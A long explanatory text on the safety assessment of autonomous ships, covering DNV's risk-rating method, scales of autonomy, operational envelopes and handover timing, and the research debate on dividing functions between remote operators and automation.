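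Active supervision doesn't explain the whole difference, because the failures also differed. The ferry had a hidden software error and the cargo ship a broken component. The team also analysed all of the ferry's navigation as one function but only a single action on the cargo ship, which made it easier to find cargo ship systems that the failure hadn't affected. The cargo ship might also score lower under the 2025 rules, because holding position and dropping anchor don't detect anything. If both depend on the operator noticing that the ship can't detect its surroundings, they add little to the operator's intervention.

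Elsewhere the results differed too little. Most of the worst outcomes involved several deaths, and the ratings fell into two groups, one with no effect on safety and one with catastrophic outcomes and too few safeguards. DNV responded by letting users record speed limits and other restrictions that affect severity. It also noted that scenarios with the same rating could differ greatly in how often the ship met the hazard, and the exposure bands now account for this. The answer to the question about built-in recovery was always "yes" because the team had assumed such recovery wherever a function had a backup. DNV acknowledged that the question would be useless if real projects did the same, but kept it for further testing.

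The most consequential change was to the independence rule. Steering, propulsion and power are involved in almost everything a ship does, including most of its safeguards. Applying the rule strictly disqualified so many safeguards that DNV considered the results too cautious. DNV therefore told users to assume that these essential functions keep working while they analyse other failures, and to analyse those functions separately.

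There is a good argument for relaxing the rule, since a conventional ship also has a limited number of propellers and a navigation fault is unlikely to coincide with an unrelated loss of power. But DNV had wanted a tool that didn't mark everything red, and this rule was producing many of the red ratings. The ratings for collision avoidance now leave out failures that would disable the ship and its safeguards together, so an authority that reads them without the separate analysis of power and propulsion will overestimate how safe the ship has been shown to be.

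DNV later returned to the cargo ship and the small ferry, and used RBAT on all the functions of ships in real projects. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that the analysis of safeguards was the hardest part, and most of the new guidance concerns it. Users could previously choose whether a failure triggers an alarm, but now they have to assume that it might not, so every safeguard needs a way to detect a silent failure. This closes the gap that the ferry exposed, and owners can no longer improve a rating by assuming that faulty software will trigger an alarm.

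### Ratings without failure rates

Kvinnesland and colleagues let users accept a safeguard when they feel confident that it meets the criteria. The judgement is yes or no, so one confident analyst can move a rating up a level. The 2022 trials can't show how much this matters, because a single team did the rating, and three of its five members later helped write the 2025 method. A better test would compare ratings of the same ship by several teams that had no part in developing the method.

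The method makes the judgements easier to challenge. Analysts have to give a reason for each rating, explain why they rejected a safeguard, and record their assumptions as requirements that someone must check later. In the voyage plan example, one assumption is that the planning and navigation systems are properly separated. A reviewer can ask the supplier whether this is true, but would find it harder to ask a useful question about a bare statement that the ship will run aground once in 10,000 years.

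Hoem and Kvinnesland consider it a strength that the method doesn't use failure probabilities. The case for leaving them out is strongest for software errors, because software doesn't wear in or out as a bearing does. Software also has too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all, so testing can't prove that it has no faults.

The drawback of leaving out probabilities is that two navigation systems with the same safeguards get the same rating, even if one supplier tested its software for years and the other for weeks. The ratings also still depend on assumptions about frequency. Kvinnesland and colleagues based the rule of one level per safeguard on IEC 61511, a standard for process-plant safety systems that grades them by how likely they are to fail when needed. Under this rule, an operator at a screen and a separate emergency controller count equally unless somebody argues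 otherwise.

Users may argue against the method's default assumptions. An emergency stop that meets a demanding machinery standard can count for two levels, and a supplier can present evidence that its software is better than the method assumes. If the ship often uses a safeguard in normal operation, users can estimate how likely it is to be out of order when needed. Suppose station keeping is unavailable for 20 hours a year and the ship needs it on five brief occasions. If the outages and the occasions are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 88 years. In the conventional risk matrix that Kvinnesland and colleagues provide for such cases, this frequency is "occasional", and the risk is high if the outcome could be a death. But the calculation fails if the rough weather that makes station keeping necessary also makes it more likely to break down.

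Independent safeguards are scarce, so Kvinnesland and colleagues expect many risks to come out as medium. For these, analysts should imagine the same failure on a conventional ship with a normal crew, and may accept the risk if the two cases are equivalent. This is the right comparison given the method's purpose, but there is no scale for making it. For the ship that doesn't slow down, the analysts would have to judge whether an officer on the bridge would do better than an operator with a camera image and a joystick. The officer can feel that the ship is still moving too fast and order someone to drop the anchor.

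## Levels of autonomy and the operational envelope

People usually describe an autonomous ship by its level of autonomy, a short label such as "degree three" or "A2", because a full list of its agents and safeguards can run to many pages. The level summarizes how much the automation does and how closely people stay involved, either for the whole ship or for one of its systems. An allocation is more detailed and names an agent for each control action. A reader can usually work out the level from the allocation, but not the reverse.

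### Three scales

IMO introduced four degrees of autonomy for a review of how its rules would apply to autonomous ships. On a degree one ship, seafarers on board are in control, with some automated processes and decision support. People control a degree two ship from another location, but seafarers on board can take over. A degree three ship is also controlled remotely but has no seafarers on board. On a degree four ship, the operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

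*A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) points out that these degrees combine the amount of automation with the location of the operators. Moving from degree two to degree three removes the crew but may leave the software unchanged. The step from three to four changes who makes the decisions.

EMSA's 2020 report sets out the scales of two classification societies. DNV's applies to single functions, and Bureau Veritas's to each automation system.

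| How people and the system share the work | DNV, 2018 | Bureau Veritas, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides and acts | M, manual | A0, human operated |
| The system advises, and a person decides and acts | DS, decision support | A1, human directed |
| The system acts once a person has confirmed | DSE, decision support with conditional execution | A2, human delegated |
| The system acts, and a person can override it | SC, self-controlled | A3, human supervised |
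| The system acts without supervision | A, autonomous | A4, full automation |

The levels in each row of the table are only roughly equivalent. At DNV's highest level, a person normally can't intervene in the function, while at A4 a person can always take control. DNV also uses the phrase "human in the loop" for both DSE and SC, although the system waits for a person in only one of them.

At A0, Bureau Veritas places the person on board, so an uncrewed ship that an operator steers by joystick doesn't fit that level, even though a person makes every decision. It fits A1 only if the system also analyses information and suggests actions. Bureau Veritas has a separate scale for where people are and how closely they watch, which covers some of what A0 leaves out.

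Lloyd's Register defines seven levels of autonomy, the Rhine navigation commission defines six, and a 1978 scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank has ten. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (Rødseth, 2018) cites a survey of 14 such scales. "Level four" therefore means little without the name of the scale.

### Two ships with the same label

Suppose two uncrewed cargo ships are both at IMO's degree three.

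| Control action | First ship | Second ship |
|---|---|---|
| Detect other vessels | Operator, on camera and radar | Software |
| Predict how close they will pass | Operator | Software |
| Select a turn | Operator | Operator, from the software's proposals |
| Turn the ship | Operator, by joystick | Software |

If the link to shore fails for five minutes, the first ship has nobody to keep watch, make decisions or steer. The second ship still tracks traffic and holds its course, but nobody can decide when to turn. The first ship's operator must give it full attention whenever it moves, while the second ship's operator may have time for other ships. An authority would want different fallback arrangements and staffing for each.

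A more detailed scale would separate these two ships, but it would have the same problem elsewhere. At A3, the system keeps a person informed and the person can always take control. That description fits both active and passive supervision, although the two are often one level apart in RBAT.

Bureau Veritas asks for the specifications of every automation system to state how people and the system divide each function, so nobody has to rely on the level of autonomy alone. When a level is used this way, it only labels the division of functions and does little harm.

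IMO seems to have reached a similar view. The definitions in the adopted MASS Code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), contain no degrees of autonomy, although the news site gCaptain describes the Code as covering four. The definitions refer instead to "modes of operation", meaning whether functions are autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. An owner has to describe each mode by naming the agents that perform and supervise the functions.

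### The dispute over levels

In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley treats the level of autonomy as one of the choices a designer makes, and defends levels as a way to compare and communicate such choices. A team choosing between software that waits for approval and software that acts unless somebody objects needs a name for each.

Some researchers use levels more ambitiously, to try to predict how well people will perform, how hard they will have to work and how well they will understand the situation. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic plant simulators, object to this use in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to David Kaber. Kaber had conceded that experiments gave inconsistent results, but wanted to keep levels because they were convenient and nobody had anything better.

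Much of the argument concerns a 2014 paper in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues analysed 18 experiments and did find consistent effects. Only four of the 18 included participants other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning took these four studies and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. They list 15 correlations between the degree of automation and outcomes such as performance, workload and situation awareness, and 12 of them are zero. For routine performance of the main task, one study shows a strong negative correlation and another shows a perfect positive one.

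This is a good reason not to base an approval on such predictions, but it doesn't show that the level has no effect. A zero here can mean only that a small study found no statistically significant difference. When Jamieson and Skraaning later published their nuclear experiment, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that it had not properly tested the prediction, partly because of its low statistical power. None of the five studies involved ships.

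Jamieson and Skraaning's examples from industry are more useful to a ship designer. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations don't fit on a single scale. Neither does a ship on which software controls the speed while an operator steers. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

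One remedy would be a separate scale for each function and each of the four stages of control. Jamieson and Skraaning fear that researchers would then only describe individual systems and stop making general predictions. That would be a failure for their science, but an authority approving one ship needs that kind of description. Sheridan doubted that anyone could make a science of allocation. In EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expects the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

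### Why levels fit ships badly

Rødseth and Wennersberg have a separate objection, based on how ships operate. In the conference abstract of their *Criticism*, they note that a voyage may last days or weeks and need little attention for most of that time. Ships are also expensive, so owners will probably always want people to supervise them. Finally, danger usually develops slowly enough for automation to warn somebody.

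An autonomy label is less informative on a long voyage, even if it is still accurate. On a two-week crossing, "human supervised" could mean that somebody watches an empty sea for 14 days, or that somebody is on call and steps in three times. To plan staffing, an owner has to know when the person must be there.

Older scales of autonomy don't help much in determining when a ship needs a person at the controls. Rødseth's 2018 paper compares Sheridan's ten levels with this need. The first four levels all require a person to be continuously available and differ only in how much the computer helps with the decision. Nobody is needed at the last four, which differ mainly in what the computer reports to people afterwards.

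Most scales end at full autonomy, which Rødseth and Wennersberg consider unlikely for ships. Somebody has to give the ship its instructions and change them during the voyage, the law will probably require a captain somewhere, and a ship in a fallback state usually needs people to help it resume normal operation. If the owner is paying for a remote centre anyway, it is often cheaper to leave the hardest situations to its operators than to develop software for all of them.

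Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that a function is either autonomous under given conditions or not, with no degrees in between. Their 2023 paper still has three modes of cooperation between people and automation, or four with full autonomy, which a critic could fairly call a shorter version of the five degrees of automation Rødseth proposed in 2018. They acknowledge that one could see nothing fundamentally new in the paper. The improvement is that each mode comes with conditions and a response time, both of which an authority can check.

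### Automatic, autonomous and the operational envelope

Rødseth and Wennersberg take their definitions from ISO/TS 23860, the International Organization for Standardization's 2022 vocabulary for autonomous ships. Equipment is automatic if it can function without human control under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if its makers have also designed and verified it to be controlled by automation, under certain conditions, "without human assistance".

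Their example is an autopilot that holds a course in the same way in three situations. If the officer knows that nothing is ahead for long enough, the autopilot is autonomous, because nobody has to watch it. Among other ships it is only automatic, because the officer has to keep judging whether the course is still safe. If the owner connects it to a radar that warns the officer early enough, it is autonomous again until the warning sounds.

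Krogmann defined autonomy as adapting to situations that nobody had anticipated. Under the ISO definition, a simple device can be autonomous in simple surroundings, while an advanced neural network is only automatic if nobody has verified that it can operate without help. The ISO definition suits authorities because they can examine evidence of verification more easily than they can judge a system's intelligence.

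The operational envelope sets out these conditions and the division of functions that applies under them. ISO includes in it both the conditions and the ways operators control the ship, so it describes what people and automation can do together. IMO wants it to cover the area, traffic, weather and connectivity, as well as how functions are divided between people and systems.

Each system also has its own, narrower set of conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. Suppose fog blocks the cameras' view on an uncrewed ship. The cameras are outside their domain, but the ship is still within its envelope if its designers planned for it to continue slowly using radar with an operator watching. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the link to the operator then fails, the ship may leave its envelope and have to enter a fallback state, such as holding position. If a ship leaves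 its envelope without reaching a fallback state, IMO calls it unsafe.

In this scheme, an ordinary handover from software to an operator is a planned event within the envelope, not a fallback, so its designers have to show that it works.

### Constrained autonomy

An automated driving system works only within its design domain, and Rødseth and Wennersberg infer that it needs a person as soon as it leaves that domain. A ship's software has to alert the operator while it can still handle the conditions, so that the operator has time to respond. In what they call constrained autonomy, the software keeps control in only a subset of the conditions it could handle, those from which it can always alert the operator early enough.

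In 2018, Rødseth contrasted constrained autonomy, in which the software has defined limits, with partial autonomy, in which the software may be just as capable but nobody has defined its limits. Under partial autonomy, neither the operator nor the system can predict when the system will need help, so somebody has to stay near the controls. A less capable system with known limits can therefore free more of an operator's time than a more capable one with unknown limits, and let the operator look after more ships.

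Known limits also make testing more manageable. Nobody can predict what a neural network trained to avoid collisions will be unable to do, but designers can restrict its use to, for example, good visibility and no more than four vessels nearby, and test it thoroughly within those limits. The operator handles the rarer situations outside them.

This leaves the operator with situations that were too unusual to test, often after a period of doing something else. Rødseth expected constrained autonomy to reduce the problems people have when they must suddenly take over, but said that he and his team had not studied this. He also did not know how easily designers could define the limits. Visibility and the size of detectable objects seem fairly easy to specify, but the difficulty of a traffic situation seems harder because it depends on what other ships do.

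A more serious weakness is that the operator depends on the software to signal when it needs human intervention. If the software mistakes a tug and its tow for two unrelated vessels, it may not raise an alarm. Constrained autonomy only deals with limits that the designers know about, so the ship still needs an independent supervisor to catch failures that the software does not detect.

### Time for a handover

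Rødseth and Wennersberg express the condition for a safe handover as TDL > TMR. TDL is the shortest time for which the automation can reliably predict that it won't need an operator. TMR is the longest time an operator needs to understand the situation and take control.

In an invented example, the software on an uncrewed ship raises an alarm when a vessel it can't classify is 3 nautical miles away and the distance is closing at 20 knots. If evasive action has to begin by the time the vessel is 1.5 miles away, the operator has 4.5 minutes to notice the alarm, find the right ship on the screens, work out what the other vessel is doing, choose a turn and command it.

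An operator who needs at most three minutes has a minute and a half to spare, but one who needs six starts the turn with only 1 mile left. Designers have to use the longest time they expect, because the handover must also work when the operator is slower than average. If the operator usually needs two minutes but needs five when also dealing with another ship, the handover fails because only four and a half minutes are available.

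The next table shows how far away the other vessel must be when the alarm sounds, if evasion still has to begin by 1.5 miles.

| Longest time the person needs | Closing at 20 knots | Closing at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 miles | 2 miles |
| 4.5 minutes | 3 miles | 3.8 miles |
| 6 minutes | 3.5 miles | 4.5 miles |
| 20 minutes | 8.2 miles | 11.5 miles |

Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that an operator in a remote centre would need less than a minute to take over. They base this partly on driving experiments, in which about seven seconds may have been enough, and assume that each operator has at most six ships and can pass difficult cases to colleagues. The estimate is their opinion rather than a measurement, and they say that nobody can give an exact figure yet.

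They give twenty minutes as an example response time for a crew asleep on board, with no one ashore as a backup. They think this might be feasible on the open sea in fair weather, with good long-range radar. In their view, having people on board instead of ashore changes how long they need to respond, but not whether a function is autonomous. This is another reason to leave the crew's location out of the definition of a level.

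### When the person needs longer

If the operator of the ship in the example needs six minutes, the owner's simplest option is to sound the alarm at 3.5 miles. This works only if the sensors are good enough, and it will probably produce more alarms about vessels that would have turned away anyway.

The ship could also go more slowly. If the uncrewed ship were travelling at 5 knots instead of 10 and met a 10-knot vessel head-on, they would close at 15 knots and the operator would have exactly six minutes. But the owner controls only one of the two speeds. Against a fast ferry at 30 knots, the same reduction would lower the closing speed from 40 to 35 knots, and the operator would have about two and a half minutes.

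Active supervision would shorten the response time, but the ship would no longer operate under constrained autonomy, and the operator would be less free to look after other ships.

Finally, the software can act if the operator doesn't. In Rødseth's 2018 version, the ship enters a fallback state automatically once the operator's allowed time has passed. If the ship needs two minutes to stop, the software has to begin stopping it by 2.5 minutes after the alarm to finish before the 4.5 minutes are up. An operator who needs six minutes would take over a ship that had already stopped, possibly in the other vessel's path.

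Sometimes no alarm distance gives the operator enough time. If the radar can't detect a small wooden boat until it is 2 miles away, the operator has only 1.5 minutes at the same closing speed. The software therefore has to hand over control or slow down when the ship enters waters where such boats are common, without waiting to detect one. Limits based on the surroundings matter more here than limits based on any particular vessel.

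IMO requires "ample time" for a person to take responsibility, but the Code's provisions on human control don't say how long that is. An owner should therefore have to state a figure and show how operators achieved it. IMO's list of alerts includes one for when a critical system exceeds "or is about to exceed" its design domain, but only an alert given before the system reaches that limit is much use for a handover.

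IMO also says that operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Rødseth and Wennersberg want operators to be free to do other things while the automation is in control. These positions are compatible if "prepared" means that the operator can respond within the stated time. If an authority takes the word to mean constant attention, the owner gains little from constrained autonomy.

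### How the allocation changes during a voyage

Rødseth and Wennersberg's three modes can all occur on the same voyage. The limits in this example are invented.

| Part of the voyage | Mode | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Operator exclusive | Controls the ship, with some help from the software |
| Coastal water with many small boats | Operator assisted | Watches closely while the software steers |
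| Open water, visibility above 5 miles | Constrained autonomous | Does other work until an alarm sounds |
| Open water, visibility below 5 miles | Operator assisted | Watches closely while the software steers |
| Arriving in port | Operator exclusive | Controls the ship, with some help from the software |

A single level of autonomy would be wrong for this ship during part of every voyage. Bureau Veritas allows the degree of automation to change during a voyage, and IMO asks for the ConOps to describe the modes, the criteria for changing between them and the procedure for each change. The table covers only navigation. Fire protection may have to be autonomous from port to port, so a change of mode in one function shouldn't automatically change the others.

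The centre can predict the change at the port approach hours ahead, so it can assign an operator and give that person time to study the traffic. Owners can also time a voyage to avoid meeting large ships in narrow waters, as Rødseth suggests. A change caused by weather may come with little notice and affect every ship in the area. The longest response time then has to include the time a ship waits while an operator takes over another ship.

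The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reviewed research on automation that adjusts the division of work during operation. Such automation generally improved people's performance and their understanding of what it was doing, and helped them recognise and recover from its failures. The NRC considered the research limited. Nuclear operators are also usually already in the control room when the division of work changes.

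The operator also has to know at every moment whether they or the software is in control, and the software's record has to match. If the operator acknowledges an alarm without taking over, the software might stop steering while the operator assumes that it is still avoiding traffic. A safer procedure keeps the software in control until the operator explicitly accepts control, and starts the fallback if nobody accepts in time.

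The ship also needs a rule for returning control to the software. With a single limit of 5 miles, control could pass repeatedly between the operator and the software as visibility drifts between 4.8 and 5.2 miles, leaving the operator too little time for other work. The owner could require the operator to take over below 5 miles and allow the software to resume only after visibility has stayed above 6 miles for half an hour.

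## Reasons for giving a function to a person or a machine

A designer who sets a rule that the operator takes over when visibility falls below 5 miles also needs a reason for preferring a person in poor visibility and software the rest of the time. Under IEC 61839, law and company policy are acceptable reasons, but Hugo and Oxstrand (2015), of Idaho National Laboratory, report that most allocation methods compare the abilities of people and machines first and consider cost, regulation and workers' health afterwards.

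### Comparing abilities

The comparison of human and machine abilities began in air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), written for the American board planning new air navigation equipment, lists eleven such abilities.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
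| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Later designers turned the list into a rule that each function should go to the person or machine with more of the abilities it needs. Under this rule, a ship in 1951 would have had a machine to hold the heading and a person as lookout, since the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night.

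In their 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues were more careful than this rule. They compared people with "present-day machines", warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build, and admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. In 1962 Fitts wrote that making a list at all had been a trap. Many objections to the rule therefore do not apply to the report.

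The rule of giving each function to whichever performs it better, a person or a machine, works only if abilities are stable, functions are independent of each other, and combining the best performer of each function produces the best team. All three assumptions are doubtful on a ship.

Software that learns to recognise vessels from thousands of images does a kind of inductive reasoning that no machine could do in 1951. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, still call the 1951 list "remarkably relevant", which is too generous to its entries on patterns and induction. They make a better point about self-driving cars, which by their account crash less often per mile than human drivers but sometimes hit an unusual object that any attentive driver would have noticed. Whether the person or the machine is better therefore depends on whether the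 designer gives more weight to average performance or to unusual cases, and the answer may change as the software is updated.

People's abilities also change, partly because of how functions are allocated. Fitts and colleagues warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some manual flying skill. Suppose an owner automates steering because the software steers slightly better than the operators. Two years later the gap may be much larger, but only because the operators are out of practice, and a new comparison will seem to confirm the original decision.

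Designers need data to compare people with machines. Jamieson and Skraaning note that Fitts and colleagues called for a research programme to supply it. Nearly 35 years later, Price reviewed allocation methods and found that they were generally hard to apply and relied on the assumption that such data would exist.

Two functions are not independent if they affect the same thing. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, give the example of a pilot who controls an aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Each change of speed alters the pitch, so the pilot has to keep correcting it. A ship slows down when it turns, so software that holds the speed and an operator who steers can also interfere with each other.

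Steering and keeping a lookout are also connected. Bainbridge (1983) observes in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control, that people who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control but may miss it in others. An officer steering through traffic has to watch the traffic. If software does the steering, the owner may lose some of that lookout without having reassigned it.

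The premise about teams is wrong because a person and a machine can perform a function better together than the better of the two does alone. Suppose a detection system misses 2 small boats in 100, and an operator watching the camera images misses 10. The rule of choosing the better performer gives the job to the system alone, which misses 1 boat in 50. If the system and the operator miss boats independently, both will miss the same boat only 1 time in 500.

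Frizell and Weir give some reason to hope that a person and a machine can catch each other's failures, because people tend to fail through inattention and software tends to fail in situations beyond its capability. The benefit disappears if the operator looks only at the system's display, or trusts the system enough to stop looking. Adding a strong performer can also make a team worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice reduced performance because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

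Another idea in the 1951 report may be more useful for ships than the list. Fitts and colleagues concluded that people are poor monitors, and that as a rule machines should monitor people. They pointed to the railways, which had long relied on people to keep trains moving and mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. They also wanted people to have active, interesting work, because activity keeps them alert and in practice. Most plans for remote centres do the opposite and have an operator watch the software. According to the report's foreword, readers would probably dispute this conclusion. Fitts and colleagues suggested testing it in places where people already worked as monitors, such as military lookout posts.

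### Automating whatever can be automated

A designer can also skip the comparison, automate every function that technology allows, and leave the rest to people. Feigh and Pritchett call this "leftover" allocation, a term they take from a 1982 book by Bailey. Few designers would defend it under that name, but it can reduce human error and labour costs. On a warship it may also remove people from danger, which Frizell and Weir count as a goal in its own right.

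*Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, raises two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, designers still have to divide functions between people and machines. The leftover principle is based only on whether automation is achievable. An owner may be able to automate radio calls to a port, for instance, but still have good reasons to assign them to a person.

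Bainbridge disputes the assumption that people can do whatever tasks are left after automation. Designers who distrust operators automate what they can specify and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. In a plant, these tasks are mostly to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires practice. An experienced process operator moves the output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Someone who has spent years watching an automated process may have lost this skill, and will have to take over just when something is wrong.

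Taking over control also requires an up-to-date picture of what is happening. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate of under a minute for a remote operator looks optimistic by comparison, though the comparison is not quite fair because the plant operators were preparing for a whole shift and the remote operator may have only one encounter to understand.

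Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. At one automated plant, the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift when no manager was present. Bainbridge uses this example to show how much skill matters to people, but manual control also gave the operators practice that the designers had taken away.

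Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or time on a simulator if that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. The more reliable a system is, the less practice its operators get, so an owner may have to spend more on training them.

Remote operation changes this argument because an operator who supervises several ships gets more practice. Suppose each ship has five encounters with other vessels a day and the software hands over the most difficult one in a hundred. An operator with one ship would handle a difficult encounter every 20 days, and an operator with ten ships every two days. The second operator gets a reasonable amount of practice, but none with the easy encounters from which ships' officers learn to judge traffic. Bainbridge worried that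 automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. A remote centre can also rely on the skills of former watch officers, but only until they retire.

Cook, Simpson and colleagues (2018), who work for the shipbuilder BAE Systems, apply the argument to ships in *Three laws good*. They use the term "residualization" for the process in which designers show that the automation is safe under conditions that are affordable to test and leave the difficult conditions to the operator.

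One example is a vessel with several control surfaces, such as rudders, any of which might fail. Four surfaces have 16 combinations of working and failed, and eight have 256. Testing steering software for every combination becomes too expensive as surfaces are added, so the designers leave the faulty cases to the operator, reasoning that people used to steer the vessel. However, those earlier crews were larger and had daily practice at steering.

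Cook and colleagues also give a hypothetical example. A system spends 90% of its time in a simple mode, where it fails 1% of the time, and 10% in a complex mode, where it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9% plus 1%, or 1.9%. If automation handles the simple mode perfectly, the 1% from the complex mode remains, so automating 90% of the operation only roughly halves the failures.

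The result is worse if people stayed competent in the complex mode by practising in the simple one, because automation takes away that practice. If their failure rate in the complex mode rises from 10% to 19%, the total failure rate returns to 1.9% and the automation has brought no improvement. These figures are not based on measurements from ships, but they show that an owner who counts only the hours under automation can badly overestimate the benefit.

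The leftover principle also makes it harder to argue that a ship is safe, because it gives the hardest cases to people, for whom the owner can claim the least reliability. Engineers do not usually assume that a person will fail less than once in a hundred demands in urgent, safety-critical tasks.

Cook and colleagues want automation to have intermediate modes that do less but can still bring the vessel home. Bainbridge, however, warns that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and says that automatic systems should fail obviously. Designers can satisfy both by making the reduced mode a distinct step. For example, the ship could drop to 5 knots and alert the operator, instead of working its thrusters harder without any alert.

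Frizell and Weir go further and would either keep the operator in control, with help from software, or automate a complete task so that nobody has to step in even if it fails. They would avoid having a person monitor the software or take over when it reaches its limits, which rules out constrained autonomy. This makes sense for a warship, where battle damage can force a handover without notice in very difficult conditions. It seems too strict for a cargo ship whose port approach can be planned hours ahead.

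If a backup system tries to recover the situation before calling the operator, the operator starts later, with more damage to deal with and less idea of how it happened. An owner whose ship has a long chain of fallback states should therefore have it alert the operator at the first step, even if the ship doesn't need help yet.

### Replacing work or changing it

Whether designers compare abilities or automate everything possible, they treat work as a set of pieces that they can move from a person to a machine without altering the rest. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this view in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, where MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Like DNV later, they hold that automation changes people's work. They add that it forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a method based on substitution can't help people and machines coordinate. They would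 rather ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

If software takes over the lookout's job of detecting vessels, a remote operator sees symbols on a screen and has to judge whether each one is a real vessel and why a boat visible on camera has no symbol. A designer who only moves "detect vessels" from the human column to the software column will leave out this work.

However, somebody still has to decide who does what. Lintern, another human factors researcher, argued that people who give up on allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. An authority can't approve a ship on the assurance that its operator and software will work well together, and designers can't plan how they will do so until they have at least a provisional idea of what each will do. The objection is a better reason to add a step to allocation than to replace it. After making a provisional allocation,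 designers should list the new work it creates and allocate that too, for instance by adding a row for matching radar contacts to camera images.

Practitioners also had doubts about formal function allocation. In 1993 Robert Fuld complained from experience that it was a frustrating way to design anything. In *The Future of Function Allocation*, Hancock and Scallen (1996) were less surprised by the complaint than by the lack of response to it, because major textbooks still championed the method.

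Fitts's list also has defenders. Cook and colleagues mention the argument that it meets important criteria for a scientific theory. It may well meet them, because it describes fairly accurately which kinds of work designers have tended to automate, but that doesn't establish what a designer should automate next.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes Bainbridge's idea in another direction, arguing that variation in how people work is usually treated as a liability to remove or control through training, procedures, design and automation. Yet few of these measures would succeed unless people adapted. An operator who handles every encounter a little differently looks worse than consistent software in a comparison of abilities, but that habit may help when a fishing fleet behaves in a way that no procedure covers. Designers still face a difficulty, because some variations are simply mistakes.

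### Five requirements

Feigh and Pritchett accept that designers have to choose how to divide functions. They reviewed the literature, much of it about aviation, and arrived at five requirements that any choice must satisfy.

| Requirement | What the designer has to check |
|---|---|
| Each agent can perform each of its functions | Ability, one function at a time |
| Each agent can perform all its functions together | Peaks in workload, long idle periods, and whether the functions make a coherent job |
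| The teamwork is feasible | The communication, interruptions and waiting that the division creates |
| The allocation supports the dynamics of the work | Whether people can change their methods and the order of their work as the situation changes |
| The allocation is a deliberate decision | Whether somebody made it early, before the equipment and interfaces existed |

Comparing the abilities of people and machines covers only the top row of the table. Feigh and Pritchett assume that no single allocation will suit every kind of operation, and they do not look for the best one.

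They also separate the authority to carry out a function, which software can have, from responsibility for the result, which stays with people. Whoever is responsible for the software's work has to check it, even if the designers never listed checking as a function. This work is easy to miss in a table that lists who or what performs each function.

In a companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) turn the requirements into measures of workload, the stability of the work environment, mismatches between responsibility and authority, incoherent allocations, interruptions by automation, the limits of the automation, restrictions on people's freedom to adapt, and mission performance. They warn that improving one may worsen another, so designers must consider them all together.

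A computer simulation can produce such measures before anyone builds the equipment. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, Johnson's report to NASA, describes a simulation of an airliner's descent and approach. It compares four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual. The researchers tested each allocation in four scenarios, including a late descent and an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how the pilot managed the work and how much the pilot could do at once, with three settings for each, which gave 144 combinations. They counted the monitoring caused by mismatches between responsibility and authority separately from other monitoring. A ship's designer could simulate a passage through a stretch of water in the same way, although the results would depend on how realistically the simulated operator behaved.

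### One operator in a busy strait

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship takes 90 minutes to pass through a strait 15 nautical miles long. A detection system uses radar, cameras and other ships' identification signals, and one operator ashore is responsible for the ship. A new vessel comes within range every two minutes, 45 in all, including 15 small boats. These figures are invented, and the miss rates are the same as before. In the harbour example in EMSA's 2020 report, DNV gave vessel detection to the navigation system alone. The requirements show what that choice would mean for this ship.

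The system and the operator can each do part of the lookout. The system can watch in every direction at once for 90 minutes without tiring, while the operator may recognise an unusual boat in a camera image. The international collision rules require a lookout by hearing as well as sight, so one of them also needs sound from the ship. The half-hour limit on attention probably still applies in a busy strait, because the operator's most valuable contribution would be to spot a boat that the system has missed, and the system rarely misses one.

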